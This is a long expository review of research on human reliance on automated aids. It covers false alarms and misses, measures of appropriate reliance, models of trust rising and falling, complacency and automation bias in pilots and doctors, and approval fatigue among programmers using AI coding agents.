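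Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, called these two responses to a warning system compliance and reliance. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, describe compliance as the tendency to take the action an alert calls for, and reliance as the tendency to refrain from acting when there is no alert. "Reliance" usually has a broader meaning, so "trusting silence" is a clearer name for the second tendency.

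False alarms mainly reduce the value of an alarm, and misses mainly reduce the value of silence. If engineers halved the example machine's false-alarm rate to 5 per cent, the chance that an alarm was true would rise from 32 to 49 per cent, but the chance of a threat during silence would hardly change. If they instead raised the hit rate from 90 to 99 per cent, the chance of a threat during silence would fall to a tenth of what it was, while the chance that an alarm was true would rise only to 34 per cent.

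Wickens and Colcombe explain in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* that operators who hear many false alarms respond late or not at all, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Operators whose machine misses threats stop trusting its silence, so they keep checking the raw information and have less attention for other work. Wickens and Colcombe cite experiments, including some by Dixon and Wickens, that tend to support this account. In several experiments, however, false alarms also made people less willing to trust silence, and results differ on whether misses make people less willing to act on alarms.

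Designers can usually reduce misses only by accepting more false alarms, because both depend on how much evidence the machine needs before it sounds. Wickens and Colcombe tested this trade-off in 2007 with student pilots. The pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a target, as a stand-in for flying, while watching a small traffic display for aircraft that would come within three miles. An automatic alert helped them even though it was wrong about 20 of every 80 aircraft. It made ten misses and ten false alarms in the first experiment, and four misses and 16 false alarms in the second.

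When there were more false alarms, the pilots complied with alerts less, but they detected conflicts more accurately and did better at the flying task. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that designers have some justification for accepting extra false alarms to avoid misses. But more than half the aircraft in these experiments were on conflicting courses, so about 72 per cent of alerts were true even in the second experiment. Wickens and Colcombe note that in some air traffic control systems well over half the alerts may be false. The cry-wolf effect could be much stronger there, and the experiments don't show whether accepting extra false alarms would still be worthwhile.

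### How reliable an aid has to be

Real operators can do worse with an aid than without one, although an operator who weighed the evidence perfectly never would, because they could ignore the aid whenever it was uninformative. In Wickens and Dixon's 2007 synthesis of earlier experiments, an imperfect aid was worse than none when its reliability was below about 70 per cent. Wickens and Colcombe, citing the same work, give a threshold of around 75 per cent and add that people may keep depending on aids below it even when they would do better to ignore them.

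*Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* describes an experiment in which students looked for visual signals with the help of a warning indicator. The students partly adjusted to how valid its warnings were, but kept responding to invalid ones until the end. Invalid warnings were especially hard to ignore when the display combined them with the information the students had to judge.

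People can also underuse a good aid. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* tested people using an accurate aid that gave a judgement and an estimate of its certainty. It compared their performance with several models of how two sources of information might combine, ranging from perfectly efficient to highly inefficient. The human-machine teams performed close to the least efficient models and combined information much less efficiently than pairs of people did. One explanation that fits all these results is that people adjust to an aid's quality, but not enough, so they rely too much on poor aids and too little on good ones.

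The 70 per cent figure can mislead where threats are rare. In the example, a machine that never sounded an alarm would be right in 95 per cent of cases but useless. A better measure is *d′* ("d-prime"), which describes how well a detector separates threats from harmless cases, regardless of how readily it sounds an alarm. Guessing gives a *d′* of zero. Wickens and Colcombe's threshold corresponds to a *d′* of about 1.35, the value for a detector with a hit rate of 75 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 25 per cent. The example machine has a *d′* of about 2.6, the expert 3.3 and the novice 1.4. A single cut-off is still only a rough guide, because an aid that worsens an expert's performance may help someone who would otherwise be close to guessing.

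### How researchers measure appropriate reliance

Many experiments count accepting wrong advice as over-reliance and rejecting correct advice as under-reliance. This judges people by whether the advice turned out to be correct, which they couldn't have known when they decided. The novice in the example would be counted as over-relying every time they rightly followed an alarm that turned out to be false.

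Simple counts also include cases where the person would have given the same answer without the machine. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people to answer first, then show them the advice and let them revise. They use only the cases where the first answer and the advice differ, and calculate two rates:

relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice ÷ cases where the person was wrong and the advice was right

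relative self-reliance = right answers kept ÷ cases where the person was right and the advice was wrong

The researchers tested these measures on 200 people, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The program advising them was normally 86 per cent accurate, but the researchers chose reviews on which it was right exactly half the time, and did not tell participants how accurate it was. Half the participants also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words that had most influenced the program.

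Without explanations, people switched to correct advice in 30 per cent of the relevant cases and to wrong advice in 28 per cent. The simplest explanation for such similar rates is that they seldom changed their minds, whatever the advice. Schemmer and colleagues instead took the 72 per cent of cases in which people resisted wrong advice to mean that they could recognise it to a high degree. With explanations, people switched in 39 per cent of cases when the advice was right and 31 per cent when it was wrong, which suggests that they could tell the difference to some extent.

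The rate at which people switch to correct advice and the rate at which they resist wrong advice can move in opposite directions, so reporting only one can mislead. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, people switched to correct advice more often when the explanation included examples than when it only highlighted features. But people given examples resisted wrong advice less often than those who received no explanation.

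Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only if the person and the machine together do better than either does alone. The teams in their experiment did not meet this standard, because they did not do significantly better than people alone. The standard is too strict for the novice in the example, whose best policy is to follow the machine every time, whether or not it sounds. That policy would score 100 per cent for switching to correct advice and zero for resisting wrong advice. The team would do exactly as well as the machine, so the best available choice would count as inappropriate under their definition.

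*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. It defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the machine when the two disagree. People over-rely if they follow it more often than the ideal decision-maker would, and under-rely if they follow it less often. The framework divides lost performance into *reliance loss*, which comes from following the machine too often or too rarely overall, and *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

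Suppose a person and a machine disagree on 100 questions, each with two possible answers. The machine is right on 90 per cent of the 60 familiar questions and 20 per cent of the 40 unusual ones. A person who always follows the machine gets 62 right. An ideal decision-maker follows it only on the familiar questions and gets 86 right, so judging case by case can add up to 24 right answers.

A real person follows the machine 70 times, on 50 familiar and 20 unusual questions, and gets 66 right. Someone who also followed it 70 times, but chose the cases as well as possible, would get 80. The best possible score is 86, so this person loses six right answers by following the machine too often (86 − 80) and 14 by following it in the wrong cases (80 − 66). Telling them to trust the machine less would do little good unless they also learned to recognise the unusual questions.

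Guo and colleagues found much the same pattern in data from an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test. People working with the machine did better than either did alone, but explanations of the machine's answers didn't improve performance further. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people rely on the machine too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the machine too often, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions.

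*When Modalities (Dis)Agree (2026)* gives another reason to distinguish the two losses. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But there was no evidence that they helped people tell correct advice from incorrect, and people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (38 per cent) as without them (40 per cent). If most of a machine's advice is correct, people can improve their score just by following it more often.

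Guo and colleagues' ideal decision-maker is hard to estimate when every case is different. Their main method treats the data as if each case's details revealed whether the machine was right, which sets the ideal too high and can exaggerate discrimination loss. They report that a more cautious method, which groups similar cases, led to the same conclusions. The framework also assumes a choice between the person's answer and the machine's, so it doesn't suit decisions such as choosing a drug dose.

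Researchers still do not agree on how to measure appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that ten simply counted how often people accepted wrong advice and rejected correct advice, while another ten used Schemmer and colleagues' two rates. The choice can change the result. If a person and a machine both start with the same wrong answer and the person keeps it, the simple count records over-reliance, while the two rates exclude the case. Twenty of the studies tested mainly laypeople or online workers, whose errors may differ from those of trained operators.

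Twenty of the 22 also had people answer before seeing the advice, which may itself change how people behave. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who answered first followed the machine at closer to the ideal rate than those who saw its prediction straight away, but they were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. Operators who see an alarm before forming their own view may therefore rely on it differently from the people in most of these experiments.

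## How people's trust in a machine rises and falls

Operators decide whether to follow a machine largely by how much they trust it, and few work out expected losses first. Hoff and Bashir's 2015 model of trust in automation, which Williams and colleagues summarise, divides trust into three layers. *Dispositional trust* is a person's lasting tendency to trust machines in general. *Situational trust* depends on circumstances, such as how hard the task is and how busy the operator is. *Learned trust* comes from what the person knew about this machine before using it and how it has performed since.

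The layers of trust matter when someone wants to change an operator's behaviour. A week of good runs may change the mind of an operator who keeps overriding the tunnel robot because they saw it fail yesterday, but it may have little effect on one who dislikes handing any job to a machine. Lee and See add that people can come to trust a machine by reasoning from evidence, by analogy (such as from its reputation) or by feeling. A newcomer has no record to reason from, so analogy and feeling probably matter more at first.

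### Trust against self-confidence

Whether people use a machine also depends on how well they think they would do the job themselves. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) reported four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators could run parts of the plant by hand or leave them to three automatic controllers, and they rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. A fault in a controller affected their trust over several trials.

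The operators' choices followed the two ratings together. Lee and his supervisor, Neville Moray, later published the relationship as an equation:

automatic control now = φ × automatic control last time + A₁ × (trust − self-confidence) + A₂ × individual bias + random variation

Here φ measures habit, and A₁ and A₂ are weights. Suppose φ and A₁ are both 0.5 and the operator's bias adds 25 percentage points. If trust exceeds self-confidence by 20 points, the operator settles at 70 per cent automatic control (35 + 10 + 25). A fault then cuts trust by 40 points, leaving it 20 below self-confidence. Automatic control falls to 50 per cent on the next trial, then to 40 and 35, before levelling off at 30. Someone watching only the operator's behaviour would therefore see the loss of trust late.

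In Lee's second experiment, a model of this kind accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variation in use of the three controllers. The third experiment repeated the result with different faults. In that experiment, the individual biases also matched people's general attitudes to automation, which are roughly what Hoff and Bashir call dispositional trust.

The equation implies that only the difference between trust and self-confidence matters. The 340 participants in the game that Williams and colleagues designed did not behave that way. They steered a penguin past six obstacles with a mouse, and before each of ten rounds they could switch an "assistant" on or off. The assistant only made the penguin respond more or less strongly to the mouse, so it helped some players and hindered others, and its strength changed after the fifth round. The fitted model sorts people into four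 hidden states and gives each a probability of switching the assistant on:

| | Low self-confidence | High self-confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Low trust | 51% | 10% |
| High trust | about 50% | 89% |

Trust strongly affected reliance on the assistant only among people who were confident in themselves. The others were about as likely to rely on it as not. Reliance therefore did not depend only on the difference between trust and self-confidence. If it had, people high in both would have behaved like people low in both, and those with high trust and low self-confidence would have relied on the assistant most.

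The researchers compared predictions using a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Their model scored 0.72, and the difference between trust and self-confidence scored 0.58. Lee and Moray's full equation, which this test did not use, adds terms for habit and individual bias and might have scored higher than the difference alone.

Self-confidence may also affect whom people blame. In the model, when players low in both trust and self-confidence did worse than in the previous round, their trust in the assistant nearly always rose while their self-confidence stayed low. Williams and colleagues take this to mean that the players blamed themselves. That is plausible, but the model divides about 3,000 round-to-round changes among 72 combinations of state and circumstance, so some of its near-certainties may be based on very few cases.

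### A running count of successes and failures

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, treat trust as a running count of good and bad experiences:

trust = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

A person starts with some *a* and *b* from their first impressions. Each success adds *s* to *a*, and each failure adds *f* to *b*. (The name "Beta model" comes from the Beta distribution, a curve over the values between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on *a* and *b* and whose average is *a*/(*a* + *b*).)

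A person with *a* = 4, *b* = 2, *s* = 1 and *f* = 3 has a trust level of 4/6, or 0.67. One failure raises *b* to 5, and trust drops to 4/9, or 0.44. Each success then adds one to *a*, so it takes six successes to get back to 0.67 (10/15).

In general, the machine needs (*f*/*s*) × (*a*/*b*) successes to make up for one failure, so recovery takes more successes when the person's trust was higher before the failure. For someone with the same weights whose trust was 0.9, *a* is nine times *b*, so recovery takes 27 successes. After long experience, a failure lowers trust less, but recovery to the same level takes just as many successes. With *a* = 40 and *b* = 20, a failure lowers trust only from 0.67 to 0.63, yet full recovery still takes six successes.

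If the machine succeeds at a constant rate *r*, trust settles at

*rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

In the example, the person's trust in a machine that succeeds 90 per cent of the time ends up at 0.75. The two figures would match only if successes and failures had equal weight. The gap doesn't prove that the person trusts the machine too little, because a trust rating of 0.75 may not mean that they expect it to succeed 75 per cent of the time.

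Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who each did 100 rounds of a simulated surveillance task. In each round, participants steered four drones and checked their pictures for threats, with help from a detector that was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time. They then rated their trust in the detector. For each person, the model learned typical values from the other 38 and then adjusted them to that person's ratings from the first ten rounds and every tenth round afterwards. Its average error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for an adapted version of Lee and Moray's time-series model. Guo and Yang think it did better partly because it lets trust stabilize over time, so that an early failure lowers trust more than a late one.

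Guo and Yang call the people the model fitted badly *oscillators*, because their trust kept swinging widely when the model predicted it would settle. Another group, the *disbelievers*, gave very low ratings throughout, whatever the drones did. People who behaved as the model predicted are the *Bayesian decision makers*. Since the researchers used the model's prediction error to sort people, "oscillator" partly means someone the model predicts poorly.

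Later experiments found the same three types. In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (2022), disbelievers had expected less of automation than the other two groups, and oscillators were more frustrated than Bayesian decision makers. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) studied 130 people and found that oscillators scored higher on extraversion and positive mood, among other traits. These links may help a designer guess whose trust will swing, but they don't explain why it swings.

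The Beta model assumes that people learn immediately whether the machine succeeded, but sometimes they find out later. Guo and Yang give the example of a home robot that reminds an elderly person of a medical appointment after the doctor has moved it. The reminder seems correct until the person arrives at the surgery. People also learn about machines from each other, and *TIP* (2023) extends the Beta model to include this. In the extended model, a person hears how much a teammate trusts a robot, compares this with their own trust and moves towards the teammate's level. The model assumes that teammates report their trust honestly.

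### Why failures usually count for more

Most of the drone operators gave failures more weight than successes (*f* was larger than *s*). But a failure can change trust more than a success does even when a person weights both equally. With *a* = 4, *b* = 2 and both weights equal to one, a success raises trust by 0.05 and a failure lowers it by 0.10, because trust that is already high has less room to rise. A steep drop after a failure therefore doesn't show that a person gives failures more weight.

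When failures are rare, they may also reduce trust less in total than successes raise it. In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), each failure had 1.5 times the effect of a success, yet total losses of trust were only 13 per cent of total gains when the robots were 90 per cent reliable. The paper attributes this to the scarcity of failures, but some other feature of the simulation must also have raised trust or limited its fall, because losses were only 53 per cent of gains even at 30 per cent reliability, when failures far outnumbered successes.

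*Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from the one behind the penguin game, studied trust in 51 people. Each participant supervised a simulated formation of robots searching a square 50 kilometres wide for 30 survivors. A wider formation moved faster but was more likely to miss survivors. Participants chose the width while also doing subtraction problems, and reported when their trust rose or fell.

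The model updates trust with one equation when the robots find survivors faster than expected and another when they find them more slowly. It also allows for intermittent communication. The robots reported progress only when it had changed enough, and the system registered a supervisor's command only when it altered the width enough. To keep participants from stopping their reports altogether, the simulation paused if 45 seconds passed without a trust report.

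The researchers classed about 59 per cent of participants as ambivalent, 33 per cent as pessimistic (quick to lose trust and slow to regain it) and 8 per cent as optimistic (the reverse). Even in the ambivalent group, a shortfall in performance had about 2.7 times the effect on trust of an equally large surplus. The pessimistic label is less secure, because the researchers grouped people only by how strongly their trust carried over from one moment to the next, and because the fitted model for the pessimists predicts that better performance slightly lowers trust, which is implausible.

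The group models had smaller worst-case errors than a single model for everyone. This suggests that a machine might benefit from identifying a new supervisor's group, although the optimistic group had only about four members.

### When people reject or prefer an algorithm

*Algorithm aversion* is people's tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that they would accept from a person. It is usually stronger when the stakes are high, when the task seems to need empathy or moral judgement, and when the alternative is a human expert or the person's own opinion. People are also often less forgiving of a machine's errors than a human's, perhaps because they expect machines to be perfect.

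In the Beta model, a doctor who weighs a program's errors more heavily than a colleague's can come to trust the worse adviser more, even when the doctor sees every outcome. Suppose the doctor gives the program's failures three times the weight of its successes, but weighs the colleague's failures and successes equally. If the program is right 90 per cent of the time and the colleague 80 per cent, the doctor's trust settles at 0.75 for the program and 0.80 for the colleague. Some extra weight on a machine's errors can be sensible, however, because a program that gets one unusual case wrong will probably get the next one like it wrong too, whereas a colleague may learn from the mistake.

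People sometimes show the opposite preference, *algorithm appreciation*. They are generally comfortable with algorithms for routine, low-risk tasks, and may favour an algorithm over a human adviser who is anonymous or distant. Letting people adjust the output can also make them more willing to use it. Because the results are mixed, it is not safe to assume that a new group of operators will show either tendency. In the penguin game, for instance, the fitted model gave players an 81 per cent chance of having high trust in the assistant before using it.

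### What an apology or explanation can repair

After a failure, a machine can try to regain trust through what it tells the operator. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) tracked people's trust ratings while a robot delivered materials in a construction task. Average trust rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after a success and fell to 57.0 after a failure. The robot then showed a sad face and apologised, and trust rose to 65.6, recovering 44 per cent of the loss. In a second task the recovery was 38 per cent. Some of the recovery may have come from people calming down.

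Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, compared four kinds of message. Their participants sorted medicines in a simulated hospital and decided, in each of 60 trials, whether to send a robot to deliver them alone or steer it themselves. The robot succeeded on its own 75 per cent of the time. After a failure it gave a short explanation (such as that it had mixed up the room numbers), a longer one that also described a remedy, an apology with a promise to do better, or a denial that blamed something else. The researchers used data from 16 people to fit a model in which trust is either high or low:

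| Message after a failure | Chance that high trust stays high | Chance that low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | 88% | 0% |
| Short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Apology and promise | 67% | 4% |

Of the messages, denial best protected trust and the long explanation best rebuilt it. A successful delivery did more than any message, with a 21 per cent chance of turning low trust into high. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denial when the robot was at fault.

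These figures are tentative. Even if all 16 people had sent the robot alone every time, there would have been only about 240 failures to divide among four messages and two levels of trust. Every failure came with a message, so the experiment can't show whether any message was better than no message. Each trial also introduced a robot with a new name, which may have weakened the promises, since the robot that promised to improve never came back.

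The scoring also meant that a message that restored participants' trust encouraged them to over-rely on the robot, unless they put a high value on the effort they saved. A successful delivery by the robot alone earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and steering by hand earned 30. At 75 per cent reliability, sending the robot alone earned 12.5 points on average, so a participant who wanted the highest score should always have steered by hand. Sending the robot alone would have earned more only if it succeeded more than about 87 per cent of the time.

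### Asking people and watching them

In most of these experiments, people reported their own trust. Questionnaires address the attitude directly, but they interrupt the work, and their results can depend on the wording. In the 2022 clustering experiment, one standard questionnaire distinguished all three types of people, while another showed no significant difference between oscillators and disbelievers. An unchanged rating is also ambiguous, because the person may have learned nothing new or may not have bothered to change it. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) therefore treats whether people change their reported beliefs and how they change them as separate questions.

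Researchers can record behaviour without interrupting anyone. They can count how often people use a machine and how often they check it. In Lee's fourth experiment, operators monitored the automation more often when they distrusted it. Other researchers have tried to infer trust from eye movements, brain activity or the skin's electrical conductance, though Guo and Yang warn that such sensors can be intrusive or sensitive to noise.

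Inferring trust from choices can also be circular. In the model of Mangalindan and colleagues, participants with high trust shifted to low trust 86 per cent of the time after steering by hand, although they had learned nothing new about how the robot performed alone. This may be only because the model counts a manual choice as a sign of low trust. The researchers checked the model's estimates against participants' own ratings, however, and the two rose together.

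A heavier workload can also raise reliance while trust stays the same. Suppose a hospital worker expects a robot to complete seven in ten deliveries on its own, and steering it by hand takes ten minutes per delivery. When there are three deliveries an hour, she steers all of them. When there are nine, she has time to steer at most six, so the robot makes at least three alone. Her reliance has risen from zero to at least a third of deliveries, but she still expects the robot to succeed seven times in ten. If it then fails and she lowers that expectation to six, she may rely on it just as much because she still has no time to steer more deliveries herself.

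If a person hands more deliveries to a robot because her workload has grown, a researcher who saw only her choices would conclude that her trust had risen. A robot that planned its behaviour around that estimate might then take on deliveries she would rather do herself. To separate the effects of trust and workload, researchers can vary the workload while holding the robot's reliability constant, and ask people what they expect of the robot as well as recording what they do.

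## Why people over-rely on machines

Operators over-rely on a machine when they follow it even though the evidence in front of them, or the consequences of a mistake, should have led them to check it or refuse its advice. By contrast, a hospital worker who leaves deliveries to a robot because she has no time to steer them herself may be making a sensible choice. Researchers use two overlapping terms to describe how over-reliance happens. Complacency is a problem of attention and means checking a machine too seldom. *Automation bias* affects decisions and is the tendency to accept a machine's advice over contrary evidence, or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

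Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. A doctor who prescribes twice the proper dose because the hospital's software recommended it makes an *error of commission*. A doctor who overlooks a dangerous combination of drugs because the software gave no warning makes an *error of omission*, provided they would have looked it up without the software. An error of omission can look just like complacency, since in both cases the operator missed something that a check would have revealed. An error of commission can happen even when the operator checks every reading and sees that some of them contradict the machine.

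Not every accident in which people followed a faulty machine is a case of automation bias. The crew of the Royal Majesty had other ways to check the ship's position and didn't use them properly, so theirs was an error of omission. The Patriot crew acted on a false classification, but almost nothing on their screen contradicted it, so they had little contrary evidence to ignore.

### Why people stop checking

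*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) attributes both complacency and bias mainly to how people allocate attention. Checking a machine takes attention that other tasks also need, and the longer the machine runs without failing, the less likely it seems that a check will find a problem. Operators therefore shift their attention to work where it seems more useful. In the experiments the paper reviews, complacency appeared mainly when people had several tasks at once. It affected experts as well as beginners, and practice alone did not remove it.

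A simple calculation shows how this could happen. A check is worth making when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the probability that the machine is wrong, *q* the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* the loss it would prevent, and *c* the cost of the check, including the work that the operator neglects meanwhile. If a check costs 1 unit, reveals 80 per cent of errors and prevents a loss of 100 units, it is worth making as long as the machine fails in more than 1.25 per cent of runs.

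Operators have to estimate the failure rate from experience. Suppose an operator keeps a running count like the one in Guo and Yang's trust model, starting with one success and one failure. After *n* successes in a row, their estimate of the failure rate is 1/(*n* + 2). It falls to 10 per cent after eight successes and to 1.25 per cent after 78, when checking no longer seems worthwhile. If the operator is busy and the burden of each check is 4 units instead of 1, checking stops seeming worthwhile after only 18 successes.

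This operator is not complacent if the machine really is that reliable. But a machine that fails in 3 per cent of runs has about a 9 per cent chance of succeeding 78 times in a row. An operator who saw such a run would stop checking a machine that fails more than twice as often as the threshold allows. They might not discover this, because they would count any failure they didn't notice as another success. Parasuraman and Manzey describe a similar loop, in which an operator who neglects a check and suffers no harm becomes readier to neglect the next one. A failure the operator notices has the opposite effect.

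The calculation also goes wrong when someone other than the operator bears the loss. A programmer in a hurry may give too little weight to the damage a faulty command would do to a colleague's work. Few people make this calculation at all, and as Bainbridge pointed out, attention lapses even in people who want to keep watching.

People sometimes look at contrary evidence and still follow the machine, which is harder to explain by a lack of attention. Parasuraman and Manzey suggest that people sometimes look at a reading without taking it in. They also discuss other explanations for automation bias: people prefer the choice that takes the least mental effort, they believe machines analyze better than they do, and they may feel less responsible when they share a task with a machine, as people sometimes do in groups.

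### Steady and changeable machines

The best-known experiment on complacency is in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh. Twenty-four people without pilot training did three jobs at once in a simple flight simulation. They kept a marker on a target with a joystick, managed the fuel, and watched the engine gauges for faults. An automatic system dealt with most of the faults, and the participants had to step in when it missed one.

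There were 16 engine faults in every ten minutes. For some participants the automatic system consistently caught either 14 of them (87.5 per cent) or nine (56.25 per cent). For the others it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. People caught about 33 per cent of the faults that the system missed when its reliability was constant, and about 82 per cent when it varied. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes with the system.

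Average reliability cannot explain this result, because the changeable system caught about 72 per cent of faults overall, the same as the average of the two constant systems. People seem to have kept checking the changeable system because its performance varied too much for them to settle on an estimate of its reliability. A second experiment supports the attention account more directly. When people had only the gauges to watch, they caught nearly all the faults that a constantly reliable system missed, so a dependable machine made them careless only when they also had something else to do.

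Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that missed faults do not prove complacency. Someone doing three tasks at once can't watch the gauges all the time, and would miss some faults even if they divided their attention perfectly. To show that people check too little, a researcher has to compare how often they check with how often they should. The 1993 experiment shows that constant reliability makes people worse at catching failures, but by that standard it doesn't show how much of the decline came from checking too little.

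The automatic system in this experiment also failed far more often than a commercial autopilot would. Even the better version missed two faults every ten minutes, which regularly reminded participants that it could fail. Operators don't get such regular reminders from a machine that fails once a month, so over-reliance could be worse in practice.

### Monitoring with an aid and without one

To show that an aid causes errors, researchers need to know how people would have done without it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made this comparison in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Their 80 student participants flew a simulated aircraft and had to respond to events that appeared on its gauges. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. The gauges were always correct, but out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction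 for another six.

People with an automated aid missed 41 per cent of the events that it did not announce. People without it missed only 3 per cent of the same events, so the events were not hard to see. The aided group had apparently begun to rely on the announcements instead of the gauges. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, people followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though a gauge in front of them showed that it was wrong.

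On average, each person with the aid missed two or three of the six events it didn't announce and followed about four of its six wrong instructions. These figures cover only the twelve events on which the aid failed. Whether it was worth having also depends on how much it helped with the other 88 and on how serious each kind of mistake would be. An airline might accept missing a few more minor events in return for faster responses to an engine fire.

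Doctors make similar errors in their ordinary work. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in the treatment of infectious diseases, describes a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10 per cent led to unnecessary treatment with drugs that control the heartbeat or thin the blood. The article also cites a study in which erroneous alerts from prescribing software increased prescribing errors overall.

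### Doctors with flawed advice from a language model

Language models, programs that generate text in answer to questions, give doctors a new kind of advice, which can cover any case and comes with fluent reasons. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial designed to measure how far doctors would follow such advice when it was wrong. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, so they had some warning that language models make mistakes.

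Each physician diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group received advice without errors. For the other group, the researchers inserted serious errors into the advice on three patients. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest of research for doctors, about 70 per cent of the participants in both groups consulted the program.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, while those given partly flawed advice averaged 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval about 7 to 21). If the second group did as well as the first on the three patients for whom its advice was sound, it must have scored about 28 points lower on the other three.

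Some of that loss may not be over-reliance, because the trial compared bad advice with good advice and had no group that worked without ChatGPT. Suppose a physician would score 70 per cent on a difficult case alone and 90 per cent with correct advice. If they were given bad advice but spotted the errors and ignored them, they would still score 70. The 20-point gap would look like automation bias, even though they had only missed out on help. The trial shows that doctors diagnose less accurately with flawed advice than with correct advice, but it can't show how much worse they do than they would unaided.

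*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals, wrong advice from an AI system reduced their accuracy significantly below their unaided performance. Correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, though this presumably refers to the odds, since a probability can't rise tenfold unless it starts at or below 10 per cent. The article also reports that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify, as one would expect if the effort of checking matters.

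Specialists can also follow bad advice on material they know well. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, they rated only 45.5 per cent correctly, and less experienced readers did even worse. The opening run of correct suggestions resembles the conditions in which the attention account predicts fewer checks, but every reader saw it, so the experiment can't show how much it contributed.

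Many people suspect that language models make automation bias worse, because confident prose makes an answer seem more certain than it is. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but notes that none of the studies it identified had tested it directly. A direct test would have to present the same wrong diagnosis both as a fluent argument and as a label with no explanation.

Doctors do not always rely too heavily on language models. In an earlier randomised study described in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. Those physicians probably relied on it too little or asked it the wrong questions. In the copilot study itself, physicians received suggestions while still interviewing a simulated patient, and they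 showed a sign of over-reliance. Researchers have only begun to examine the problem among students, and *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), a pilot exercise for second-year medical students, describes the evidence from that stage of training as limited.

### Approving what a coding agent does

AI coding agents are programs, built on language models, that edit files and run commands to complete a task. Many ask for the operator's consent before certain actions. A doctor may consult a language model a few times a day, but a programmer who works with coding agents may have to judge dozens or hundreds of these requests. *Approval fatigue* is the decline in attention to the requests after many routine ones.

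Programmers approve nearly all the permission requests they get from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported an approval rate of 93 per cent. A few months later, in August 2026, the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported 97 per cent and took the high rate as a sign that many users click through without reviewing each command. Users may have become less careful between the two reports, but the agent may also have made fewer bad requests, or the mix of users may have changed.

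Anthropic sells the product whose users it measured. It published the 97 per cent figure to support a decision to replace most permission requests with an automatic check, and reported that business customers who switched completed about 25 per cent more code changes. The company therefore had a commercial reason to present human approval as a weak safeguard. Its figures may still be right, but outsiders cannot inspect the records behind them.

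*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence from interviews with 18 software practitioners and a later survey of 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions on permissions, about 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skim them, and 21 per cent said they approve by default (people could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but stopped after seeing many similar requests.

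Time pressure has the same effect. A programmer with a three-hour deadline told the researchers that he would read nothing and only test whether the result ran. Another said that careful approval defeats the purpose of a fast assistant, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". In the earlier calculation, a deadline makes the time spent on each check matter more, but it doesn't make an error less likely.

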